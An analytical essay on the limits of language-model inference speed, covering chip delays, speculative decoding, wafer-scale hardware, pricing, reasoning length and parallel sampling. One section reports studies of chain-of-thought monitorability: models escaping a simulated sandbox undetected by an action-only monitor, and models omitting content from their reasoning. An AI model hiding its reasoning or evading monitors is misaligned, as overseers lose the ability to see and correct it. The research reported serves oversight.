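Measurements on real chips support the emphasis on delay. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on software that had already eliminated most other overheads. Going from one H200 chip to eight cut the time per token from 2.73 milliseconds to 1.43, making the model 1.9 times as fast. Reductions took up 30 percent of the remaining time. When the researchers removed the reductions to measure their effect, the model ran 43 percent faster, though its output was useless.

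A reduction across eight chips took 5.1 microseconds, of which 3.2 were spent waiting at barriers, where every chip confirms that the others are ready before any continues. Taneja and colleagues had the chips fetch each other's data without waiting and check afterwards that it had been ready. They also had the network switch do the adding. With one other change, this cut the reduction to 2.4 microseconds and made the whole model run nearly 19 percent faster. Good engineering can clearly still help, but the gain is modest for such a large cut in the delay.

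Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a simple model of speed to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. In the best fit, chips used only 30 percent of their memory bandwidth and lost a fixed 5 milliseconds on every forward pass. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's recent chips could read all of Kimi's weights in 0.9 milliseconds at full bandwidth, or about 3 at 30 percent, so the fixed loss is longer than the reading time even at the lower bandwidth. If nothing reduced that loss, a chain could never exceed 200 forward passes a second, however fast memory became. The 5 milliseconds is an average over many set-ups, some probably not tuned for speed, and it covers everything the model of speed leaves out. It gives an idea of how far ordinary practice is from the ideal, but it isn't a physical limit.

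### The price of speed

In the simple formula, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. At the fastest setting, messages take about twice as long as reading, so the chips sit idle two-thirds of the time. In the remaining third, they can still serve a full batch of 300 chains, which uses all their arithmetic capacity. The ratio is slightly lower in the 70-billion-parameter example, at 2.6, because reading takes 1.6 of the 4.2 milliseconds.

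Erdil calls this result unrealistic, because it depends on a network of unlimited capacity. The chips have to exchange a separate list of numbers for each chain in the batch. With 100 chains per chip and a fairly wide model, the extra data adds about 16 microseconds to every reduction among eight H100s, several times the delay that Taneja and colleagues measured. To keep chains fast, the operator has to run fewer of them together, so each reading of the weights serves fewer chains.

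Benchmarks show a much higher cost for speed. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, measures how the cost of running an open reasoning model changes with its speed on two Nvidia systems.

| Tokens a second in each chain | Cost per million tokens, GB200 NVL72 | Cost per million tokens, B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| 150 | $0.32 | $0.93 |
| 175 | $0.74 | $1.26 |
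| 200 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

Doubling the speed from 125 to 250 tokens a second multiplies the cost by 22 on the GB200 system and by about five on the B200. Steinhardt's rule implies an increase of about 40 percent. The GB200 system links 72 chips in one rack, which makes it very cheap at moderate speeds, but this advantage disappears by 225 tokens a second.

Tokens cost more at higher speeds because each chip produces fewer of them. SemiAnalysis reports that a newer system, the GB300, produces 12,534 tokens a second per chip when each chain runs at 93 tokens a second, and 5,394 when each runs at 162. That is about 135 chains per chip at the lower speed and 33 at the higher. Running every chain 1.7 times faster therefore cuts the number of chains per chip by about three-quarters and total output by more than half.

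Customers can already buy some of this speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for a higher price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, output cost $150 per million tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. With Opus 5, the fast price fell to $50, according to Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*.

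At launch, Anthropic advised customers to keep long autonomous runs on the standard setting. That makes sense when nobody is waiting for the result, but a company would be waiting if its next model depended on it. To match the speeds that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, so a token produced twice as fast is worth eight times as much. If AI companies value speed in their own research to a similar degree, they will run it well above the speeds they sell by default. Epoch AI's spot checks in 2026 found default speeds of 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So today's typical speeds mostly reflect what operators choose to pay for and are a poor guide to the maximum.

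### How far hardware could go

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, looks for the upper limit on the speed of producing tokens. It describes hardware only by its arithmetic rate, its memory size and bandwidth, and the delay of each exchange between chips, and it assumes that software adds no overhead. The time per token is then the time for arithmetic or for reading memory, whichever is longer, plus the time for exchanges between chips.

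The main example is Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, stored at one byte each across 128 chips with current memory. Each of its 126 layers needs three exchanges between chips, and each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, for a total of 0.57 milliseconds per token. Reading the parameters from memory takes a little longer than that. With both times added together, a single chain of reasoning runs at about 750 tokens a second.

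Erdil's full model gives a maximum of only 122 tokens a second for the same network on H100s, even with a smaller model drafting tokens in advance. Davies and colleagues assume somewhat faster memory, but most of the gap probably comes from their shorter exchange delays. Their 1.5 microseconds per exchange is a target based on other kinds of fast hardware, and it has to hold across 128 chips. Taneja and colleagues cut the time from 5.1 microseconds to 2.4 on eight chips in a single server. If each exchange took 5 microseconds, adding the reading and exchange times for the 405-billion-parameter model would give about 370 tokens a second instead of 750. The Nvidia figure is therefore best treated as an estimate of what 2025 chips could do with near-perfect engineering.

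Better memory raises the limit. Davies and colleagues considered HBM4, the successor to the memory in current AI chips, and memory stacked directly on the processor, which would provide roughly four to seven times the bandwidth. They also considered designs that keep the whole model in fast on-chip memory, including special-purpose chips the size of a silicon wafer. Quadrupling the bandwidth makes chains run about three times as fast. Across the technologies in the study, speeds reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second even with long contexts. They conclude that hardware speeds above 2,000 tokens a second are well within reach.

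They don't think hardware alone can reach 10,000 tokens per second. At that speed a token takes 0.1 milliseconds, and the 405-billion-parameter model needs 378 exchanges in that time. Even if memory access and arithmetic took no time, each exchange would have to finish in 0.26 microseconds, about a tenth of the best time that Taneja and colleagues measured. To reach that speed, the models would have to be smaller, hold less context or do more of their generation in parallel.

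A chain of a million tokens takes about seven hours at the 41 tokens a second that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged. It would take 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second and eight minutes at 2,000. These limits leave room for a speed-up of perhaps 20 to 50 times over current practice, most of which would require hardware or engineering that operators don't yet have. After that, further gains depend on memory and links, which improve slowly.

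Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that between 2012 and 2022, one measure of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They also report that the bandwidth of a single stack of the memory used in AI chips rose from 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, doubling about every three and a quarter years. Serial speed rises more slowly than bandwidth. In Erdil's full model, the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B without drafting is 105 tokens a second on the V100, 132 on its successor the A100, and 152 on the H100, an increase of about 45% over two generations of chips.

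Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, argue that designers have optimized the networks between chips for capacity, when delay matters more for generating tokens. These networks were built for training, which moves large amounts of data and can tolerate delay, whereas generating tokens involves frequent small messages. Ma and Patterson suggest networks with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results on the way, and much more memory per chip, so that a model fits on fewer chips. Hardware makers have only recently had a reason to reduce this delay, so the slow progress of the past may be a poor guide to the next few years.

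### Long contexts

So far the chains have been short enough for the cache to be negligible. As a chain grows, its cache takes longer to read, so each new token takes longer too.

A long context slows a single chain only mildly, because the weights are so large. In Llama 3 405B, 64,000 tokens of context take up about 16 gigabytes, compared with about 400 gigabytes for the weights. A million tokens would need about 260 gigabytes. Under the Nvidia study's assumptions, a chain of that length would run about a quarter slower than a short one.

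Throughput falls because batching can't spread the time spent reading the caches across chains. The table shows Davies and colleagues' results for chips with current memory. The total throughput is reached by filling the memory with as many chains as it can hold, each running at only 17 to 43 tokens a second.

| Model and chips | Fastest single chain, 4,000 tokens of context | Fastest single chain, 128,000 tokens | Total throughput, 4,000 tokens | Total throughput, 128,000 tokens |
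|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8 chips | 486 | 378 | 48,000 | 1,500 |
| Llama 3 70B, 128 chips | 2,100 | 1,900 | 822,000 | 26,000 |
| Llama 3 405B, 128 chips | 776 | 743 | 337,000 | 16,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 128 chips | 661 | 657 | 1,500,000 | 112,000 |

On 128 chips, moving from short to long contexts slows a single chain of Llama 3 405B by about 4 percent but cuts the whole system's output by 95 percent.

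The table also shows that devoting all 128 chips to one chain cuts throughput by a factor of about 400 for Llama 3 70B with short contexts. Most of this loss is easy to avoid. Davies and colleagues find that slowing the chain from 2,059 tokens a second to 1,913 lets the operator add enough other chains to get nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The true gain is probably smaller, because their calculation, like Erdil's simple formula, assumes that each exchange takes the same time however many chains share it. With long contexts this gain largely disappears, because the chips have to read a separate cache for every extra chain.

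Erdil calculates the cost for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, each chain's cache takes up 36 gigabytes and the weights take up 244, so with more than seven chains in a batch, the chips spend longer reading caches than reading weights. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens, and changing the batch size doesn't lower that. Designers have responded by changing the attention step. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values that takes up a sixth as much space per token but requires more arithmetic. In the table, it loses less throughput than the Llama models.

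Logs from real use show the same mild slowdown in individual chains. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Codex's writing speed fell from about 74 tokens a second to 55 as the context grew from about 12,000 tokens to 185,000. Claude's speed, which includes the wait before the first token, stayed between 50 and 54 tokens a second over most of its range of context lengths and fell to about 43 only near 740,000 tokens. Speeds varied widely at every context length, so other factors, such as server load, probably mattered too.

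Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, could produce if they ran a model like Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second or more per chain. The total was 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. The lower figure is probably more realistic for automated researchers, because the median step in the *TraceLab* logs started from about 126,000 tokens of earlier text for Claude and 116,000 for Codex.

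## Ways to make a single chain finish sooner

The time a chain takes is its number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. Better chips, better serving software and new ways of generating text reduce the time per token, while training and model design can reduce the number of tokens. Tripling the speed and halving the number of tokens should let a chain finish in a sixth of the time. In practice, some of the methods interfere with each other, so the combined speedup is smaller.

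### Keeping the weights on the chip

Ordinary AI chips keep a model's weights in stacks of memory beside the processor and fetch them again for every token. Memory built into the processor is much faster but takes far more room per byte. One way to get more of it is to use a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips, as a single chip. Davies and colleagues give figures for a design of each kind. The last two columns are calculated from those figures for a model with 405 billion parameters at one byte each.

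| Design | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Time to read all of its memory | Units needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with current stacked memory | 96 gigabytes | 4 | 24 milliseconds | 5 |
| Chip with only on-chip memory | 0.5 gigabytes | 117 | 4 microseconds | about 800 |
| Wafer-sized chip | 11 gigabytes | 2,250 | 5 microseconds | 37 |

An operator using wafers can put a few layers on each one and pass the token from wafer to wafer. With 37 wafers each taking 5 microseconds to read its weights, reading all the weights takes about 0.18 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for 128 ordinary chips reading their shares simultaneously. Wafers also shorten the exchanges between processors that limit ordinary chips, because the messages stay on the wafer. Davies and colleagues assume 0.8 microseconds per exchange instead of 1.5. With 378 exchanges per token,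 reading the weights and exchanging messages take roughly half a millisecond in total, which allows about 2,000 tokens a second.

Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, has reported speeds in this range for very large models. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026) summarises a company post about running Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters, on 59 wafers at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second. Each hop between wafers takes 2 microseconds, so the hops take about 0.12 milliseconds per token, between a tenth and a quarter of the total time. The summary is machine-written, so its details are less certain than the original post's, but the numbers are consistent with each other.

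Smaller models run faster. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports 2,100 to 2,500 tokens a second for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras's newest system and up to 3,431 for Gemma 4 31B on a Groq system.

The drawback is cost. Davies and colleagues find that chips with ordinary stacked memory produce more tokens per dollar and per watt, and that only a new kind of memory would change this. Operators can reduce this cost by using each kind of chip for what it does well. Reading a prompt is parallel work that ordinary chips handle efficiently, so Cerebras now leaves it to them and uses its wafers only for generating the output. Talpade (2026) reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that this produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. This lets more customers run fast chains but doesn't speed up any single chain. The cloud company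 Gimlet is combining Cerebras wafers with ordinary chips in a similar way, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reports a goal of up to 3,000 tokens a second.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one forward pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model computes how likely it would have been to write each one. It can do this for all of them in parallel because they already exist, like the tokens of a question. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails a test based on these probabilities, and throws away the rest.

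The test ensures that the output has exactly the same probabilities as the large model's. Suppose the small model gives "the" a probability of 0.8 and "a" a probability of 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The software always accepts a drafted "a", since the small model proposes it too rarely. It accepts a drafted "the" three times out of four (0.6 divided by 0.8), and otherwise writes "a" instead. So "the" appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, matching the large model's probability. The software accepts 80 percent of the drafts in this example.

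Call the acceptance rate a and the number of drafted tokens k, and assume that the rate is the same at every position. The first drafted token survives with probability a, the second with probability a² because both have to pass, and so on. The large model's pass also supplies one token of its own, which either replaces the rejected token or follows a draft that passed in full. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

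1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average. But the small model drafts one token at a time while the large model waits. If each small pass takes 5 percent as long as a large one, a round of four small passes and one large pass takes 1.2 times as long as a large pass alone, and the chain runs 2.8 times as fast.

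Longer drafts soon stop helping. Drafting eight tokens raises the gain to 3.1, but drafting sixteen lowers it to 2.7, because most of the later guesses are discarded. Even if drafts were unlimited in length and took no time, the gain could not exceed 1 / (1 − a), which is 5 here. The acceptance rate matters more. At 0.6, four drafted tokens make the chain only 1.9 times as fast, and at 0.9, eight drafted tokens make it 4.4 times as fast.

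Checking a draft adds little time only when the chips have spare computing capacity. A chip already serving a full batch of chains has none, so checking the extra tokens slows every chain in the batch. Drafting therefore suits an operator who has already chosen to run a few chains fast.

### Writing many tokens at once

A text diffusion model starts from a block of blanks or random tokens and revises the whole block over a series of passes, rather than producing tokens in order. If it fills a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass. Google demonstrated an experimental model of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025.

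The weakness of diffusion is that it chooses the tokens in each pass independently of each other. A model that has to fill two blanks with the name of a city may give "New York" and "Los Angeles" similar probabilities, and produce "New Angeles". Another pass can fix this, but each extra pass reduces the time saved. Text in which each step depends closely on the last, such as a proof, probably needs the most passes, so diffusion may save the least time on the kind of reasoning that takes longest. Diffusion is also more an alternative to speculative decoding than an addition to it, since both raise the number of tokens per pass.

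### Speeds and prices in 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, which runs on Cerebras wafers, is the fastest service announced for a frontier model in 2026. OpenAI opened it to a small group of customers in August. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second with no loss of quality. Er compares this with speeds measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds Ultrafast 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 at its standard setting and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. That implies about 68 and 150 tokens a second for the Claude models.

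The fast modes that any developer can buy are much slower than this. OpenAI promises enterprise customers more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests on to AI providers, measured a median of 84 tokens a second for its fast mode on live traffic. Anthropic advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no figure in tokens a second.

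| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast mode price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 |

These prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page for developers. Both companies charge double for speed, whereas Anthropic's first fast mode cost six times the standard price. (Speed cost far more than this in SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, but frontier models start from lower default speeds, where going faster is cheaper.)

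The premium for fast mode is trivial for a single chain. A million tokens from Astra in fast mode cost $100 and take about 3.3 hours. The premium matters more for a large group of agents. The 130 billion output tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would cost $6.5 million at Astra's standard price and $13 million in fast mode, though a company in a hurry might still find the speed worth the extra money.

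### Fewer tokens for the same task

A reasoning model learns how long to think from the way its developer scores its attempts. If the developer rewards only correct answers, training does not discourage long chains, and the model may check the same step five times. The developer can discourage this by deducting points for length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and loses 0.1 points for every 10,000 tokens used. A correct answer then scores 0.9 if it takes 10,000 tokens and 0.7 if it takes 30,000, so training favours the shorter chain.

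The length penalty has to be mild, or the model learns to give up. Under the same rule, a correct answer that needs 120,000 tokens earns −0.2, so a quick wrong guess scores better. Research problems are the most likely to need that many tokens. A developer can avoid this by comparing the length of each correct attempt only with other correct attempts at the same problem, so that the model isn't penalized for the extra tokens a hard problem requires.

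Developers also let users choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, from low to max. Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with low effort for straightforward tasks. On hard tasks, lower effort can make answers worse, so it saves time without hurting quality only when the extra thinking would not have improved the answer.

A stronger model can finish a task sooner and still do better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer to do office work. In simulations of the time taken, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. That makes Astra about 1.9 times as fast. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much less Astra writes, because the times include waiting for programs to respond and Astra may have taken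 fewer wrong steps.

Reasoning chains can probably still be shortened a good deal. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on gwern.net, calls written reasoning highly wasteful and proposes using terser phrasing, removing useless branches, and enlarging the vocabulary so that each token carries more text. It also suggests training a model to do in a few forward passes what it used to write out in full.

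### Reasoning without writing it down

Models have become much better at solving problems without writing out their working. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems this way. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier reached only about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models took.

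Much of a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Success at this stage is often measured by perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to a model's architecture also help. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link, and its author, draganover, asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures. If the link holds, every improvement in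 pretraining also shortens the reasoning a model must write for a task of given difficulty.

In an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, though, results move only up from layer to layer during a single pass. A model with 80 layers can therefore do at most 80 layers' worth of dependent steps before it writes a token, however long the text it has read. To continue, it has to write a token and start again at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that long serial reasoning in such models has to pass through the written chain.

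A looped transformer relaxes this limit by running the same layers several times before it writes a token. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one, according to draganover. The loops still run one after another, and four loops through all the layers take about as long as four ordinary passes because the chips have to read the weights and exchange partial results each time. Looping saves time only if each loop advances the reasoning more than writing another token would.

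A chain of reasoning would plausibly finish sooner if each step could pass the model's internal state to the next instead of just one token, because a token carries very little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the 8,192 numbers that Llama 3 70B passes from one layer to the next take up about 131,000 bits. A model surely uses only a small part of this capacity, and nobody has shown that thousands of times more bits mean even ten times more progress per step.

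A more radical design would carry the internal state forward from each token to the next, so that a model could reason for hours without writing anything. This would remove the limit on hidden serial steps, but it would also slow the model down, because each position would have to wait for the internal state of the one before. The large model could no longer check several drafted tokens at once, so speculative decoding would stop working. It also could no longer read long prompts in parallel.

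To estimate generously how much time unwritten reasoning could save, suppose a problem takes a mathematician 100 hours, or 150 stretches of 40 minutes. If a model could do each stretch without writing out its reasoning, and then write down a result of 200 tokens, the whole chain would come to 30,000 tokens and take about six minutes at 84 tokens a second. A million-token chain takes over three hours at that speed. But a model with a 95 percent chance of getting each stretch right would get through all 150 without a mistake only about once in 2,200 attempts. To do better, it has to check its work, which would require writing much of it down.

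### What people can no longer read

Written reasoning slows a model down, but people and other AI systems can inspect it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. A monitor can read a long chain quickly because it processes the text in parallel, so almost all of the delay comes from writing the chain.

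*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that see the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. Shortening a chain or moving it into internal states therefore tends to remove evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They measured what a model can do without a chain and how well it can control what its chain shows, but they call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

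AISI's tests give some idea of how much protection is left when a monitor can't see a model's reasoning. Researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The 45 percent figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Watching actions therefore still gives some protection, but it is a weaker substitute for reading the reasoning than it was a year earlier.

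AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Long written chains are safer partly because they give a model more chances to reveal something it meant to leave out.

Short chains can be made more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) experimented on models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it. They added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, and monitorability improved in every case. Their method would not help with reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down.

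Developers are thus trading oversight for speed and capability, in some cases knowingly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. A company that insists on readable reasoning for its automated researchers will probably have slower ones. Nobody has published a comparison of two equally good models that differ only in whether their reasoning is readable, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

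### How much the gains add up to

The table shows how much sooner a chain could finish a task of fixed difficulty than it would at standard 2026 speeds for frontier models, about 68 tokens a second.

| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serving on wafers, 68 to 750 tokens a second | 11 | Reported for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A stronger model that finishes sooner | 1.9 | Simulated timings, GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol |
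| Faster hardware, 750 to between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens a second | 2.7 to 4 | Projected from Davies and colleagues and Gimlet's goal |
| Better drafting | 1 to 1.6 | Projected from the formula above |
| Further cuts in written reasoning | 1.5 to 3 | A guess |

The gains that companies have already reported multiply to a factor of about 20. OpenAI announced Ultrafast for Sol, so even this figure holds only if the same hardware would run Astra as fast. The projected gains multiply to a factor of between 4 and 19.

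The lower half of that range is more likely because several of the gains overlap. Services that advertise high speeds probably already use speculative decoding, so multiplying their speeds by 2.8 would count it twice. Faster hardware also makes drafting less useful. The small model still has to run its own layers one after another, so on very fast chips each of its passes takes longer relative to a pass of the large model. If a small pass takes 20 percent as long as a large one instead of 5 percent, the gain in the earlier example drops from 2.8 to 1.9.

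Shortening the reasoning also makes drafting less effective. Training presumably removes the most predictable words first, and those are the words a small model guesses best. If halving the number of tokens lowers the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.6, the chain runs 1.4 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Length penalties and better pretraining remove some of the same text, so their combined speedup is less than the product of their separate speedups.

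Allowing for this, a further speedup of 5 to 10 times seems reasonable, which would bring the total to 100 to 200 times. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a system that already ran at 1,500 tokens a second and guesses that a programming task could be cut from 1,500 milliseconds to 10, a further speedup of 150 times. That would require a heavily simplified model, possibly with its weights built permanently into the circuits. The guess is also about a short program, so it is weak evidence about weeks of research.

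A chain of a million tokens takes about four hours at standard speed. The reported gains would cut that to about 12 minutes, and the projected gains would cut it to between 1 and 2.5 minutes.

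## One long chain compared with many short ones

Instead of speeding up one long chain, a laboratory can use parallel sampling, which means running many shorter chains on the same problem at the same time and keeping the best answer. In the basic form, each chain starts from the same question and cannot read what the others have written. Adding chains costs money but hardly delays the result, so if many short chains could do the work of one long one, a laboratory could avoid most of the waiting by paying for more chains.

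### The chance that one of many tries succeeds

The simplest case is a problem with a reliable checker, such as the software that checks formal proofs. Suppose that each chain finds a right answer with probability p, independently of the others. All k chains fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one chain succeeds | Chains needed for an even chance | Chains needed for a 95 percent chance |
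|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 693 | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

If each chain is a million tokens long, 69 of them cost about $3,500 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price, and 693,000 cost about $35 million. Either way, getting the answer takes about as long as writing one chain.

Sampling is therefore a good way to solve problems that a model already sometimes solves. But p usually falls as chains get shorter, and it can fall very fast. Suppose a problem involves ten choices between two equally promising steps, and the model finds out whether a step was right only after taking it. A chain that never turns back has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so it takes 710 such chains to have an even chance that at least one succeeds. A single chain that goes back after each wrong step always succeeds, and needs 15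 steps on average instead of ten. Running the 710 chains in parallel therefore takes a third less time than running the single chain. With 20 choices, the same reduction in time and the same even chance of success require about 727,000 chains.

### Voting when there is no checker

Many problems have no checker. A common substitute is majority voting, which takes the answer most chains give. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each chain picks the right one 60 percent of the time. A vote among 11 chains is then right about 75 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98 percent. If each chain picks the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the vote among 11 is right about 25 percent of the time, and the vote among 101 about 2 percent.

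Voting across many chains almost always selects the model's most common answer, even when it's wrong. As chains are added, accuracy on a test therefore levels off at the share of questions where the most common answer is right. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers, whereas two hundred proposals for an experiment would probably all be different.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how often models write a right answer but fail to choose it. Five inexpensive models each wrote three answers to every problem and then chose one. On 60 hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next wrote at least one right answer for 38 but chose a right answer for only 30, compared with the 31 it had solved with a single try.

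On programming problems, 457 of the 500 sets of three programs contained a working one, but the models' own choices produced only 376 correct submissions. Many of the losses occurred because the choosing step returned no usable choice. Yang and colleagues got 453 correct submissions when they instead ran each program on the few example tests that come with the problem. Even an incomplete check can be enough, but it has to be quick, and in much of research the only good check is an experiment.

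### Why some problems need many steps in a row

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, gives a reason to expect that short chains can't always replace long ones. The number of layers in a transformer limits how much sequential computation it can do in one forward pass, so it needs a longer chain to do more. A thousand short chains contain as many steps as one chain a thousand times as long, but a step in a short chain can build only on the earlier steps in that chain.

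*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines parallel and serial problems using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem is parallel if it can be solved by circuits whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size N, and whose depth grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. Depth is the length of the longest series of gates that have to wait for one another. For an input of a million symbols, log N is about 20, so the depth might be 20 or 400 but nowhere near a million. The paper calls all other problems inherently serial.

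One of their examples is Rule 110, which acts on a row of black and white cells. Each cell's colour in the next row depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so a list of eight cases describes the rule. A machine with one processor per cell can work out an entire row at once, but it can't start on a row before it has finished the one above. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. A general shortcut to row one million would therefore be a shortcut for every other computation of that length.

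A transformer can compute only a limited number of rows of Rule 110 in one forward pass. To get further, it has to write down its current row and continue from there. A million copies that each write only a few tokens will all reach about the same row and get no further.

This argument depends on the conjecture that TC, the class of parallel problems, is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Liu and colleagues assume this conjecture, which is widely believed. If the two classes were equal, even Rule 110 would have a fast parallel solution.

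The conjecture also allows speedups by a constant factor. In Rule 110, a cell's colour two rows down depends on five cells, so a machine with a 32-entry lookup table can skip every other row. Each further row multiplies the size of the table by four. A machine can run ten times faster by jumping ten rows at a time, because the table it needs has about two million entries and fits easily in memory. Jumping 30 rows would take about two billion billion entries, which is too many to be practical. Takeoff forecasts depend on factors of about this size, but these factors don't affect a problem's complexity class.

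Research may also be less serial than these results suggest for other reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that their arguments concern the hardest cases of a problem, and that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. Researchers also choose their problems and can look for ways around a hard calculation. And some problems are so hard that the total amount of computing matters more than its order. As far as anyone knows, searching for a proof of a given length is one of them. The finished proof may be fairly short, with most of the work going into failed attempts, and those attempts can run in parallel as separate chains.

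### A theorem about long and short chains

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about parallel sampling. Its task uses a network of points joined by links, made up of two unconnected pieces with the same shape. The model gets a list of all the links in random order, a starting point, and two end points, one in each piece. It has to say which end point is connected to the start, and a random guess is right half the time.

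For a network of n points, the theorem has two parts:

- One chain whose length grows as a fixed power of n can always solve the task. It can list the points one link away from the start, then those two links away, and so on.
- If each chain has a fixed maximum length, however large the network, then majority voting does hardly better than chance on large networks. This holds even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of n.

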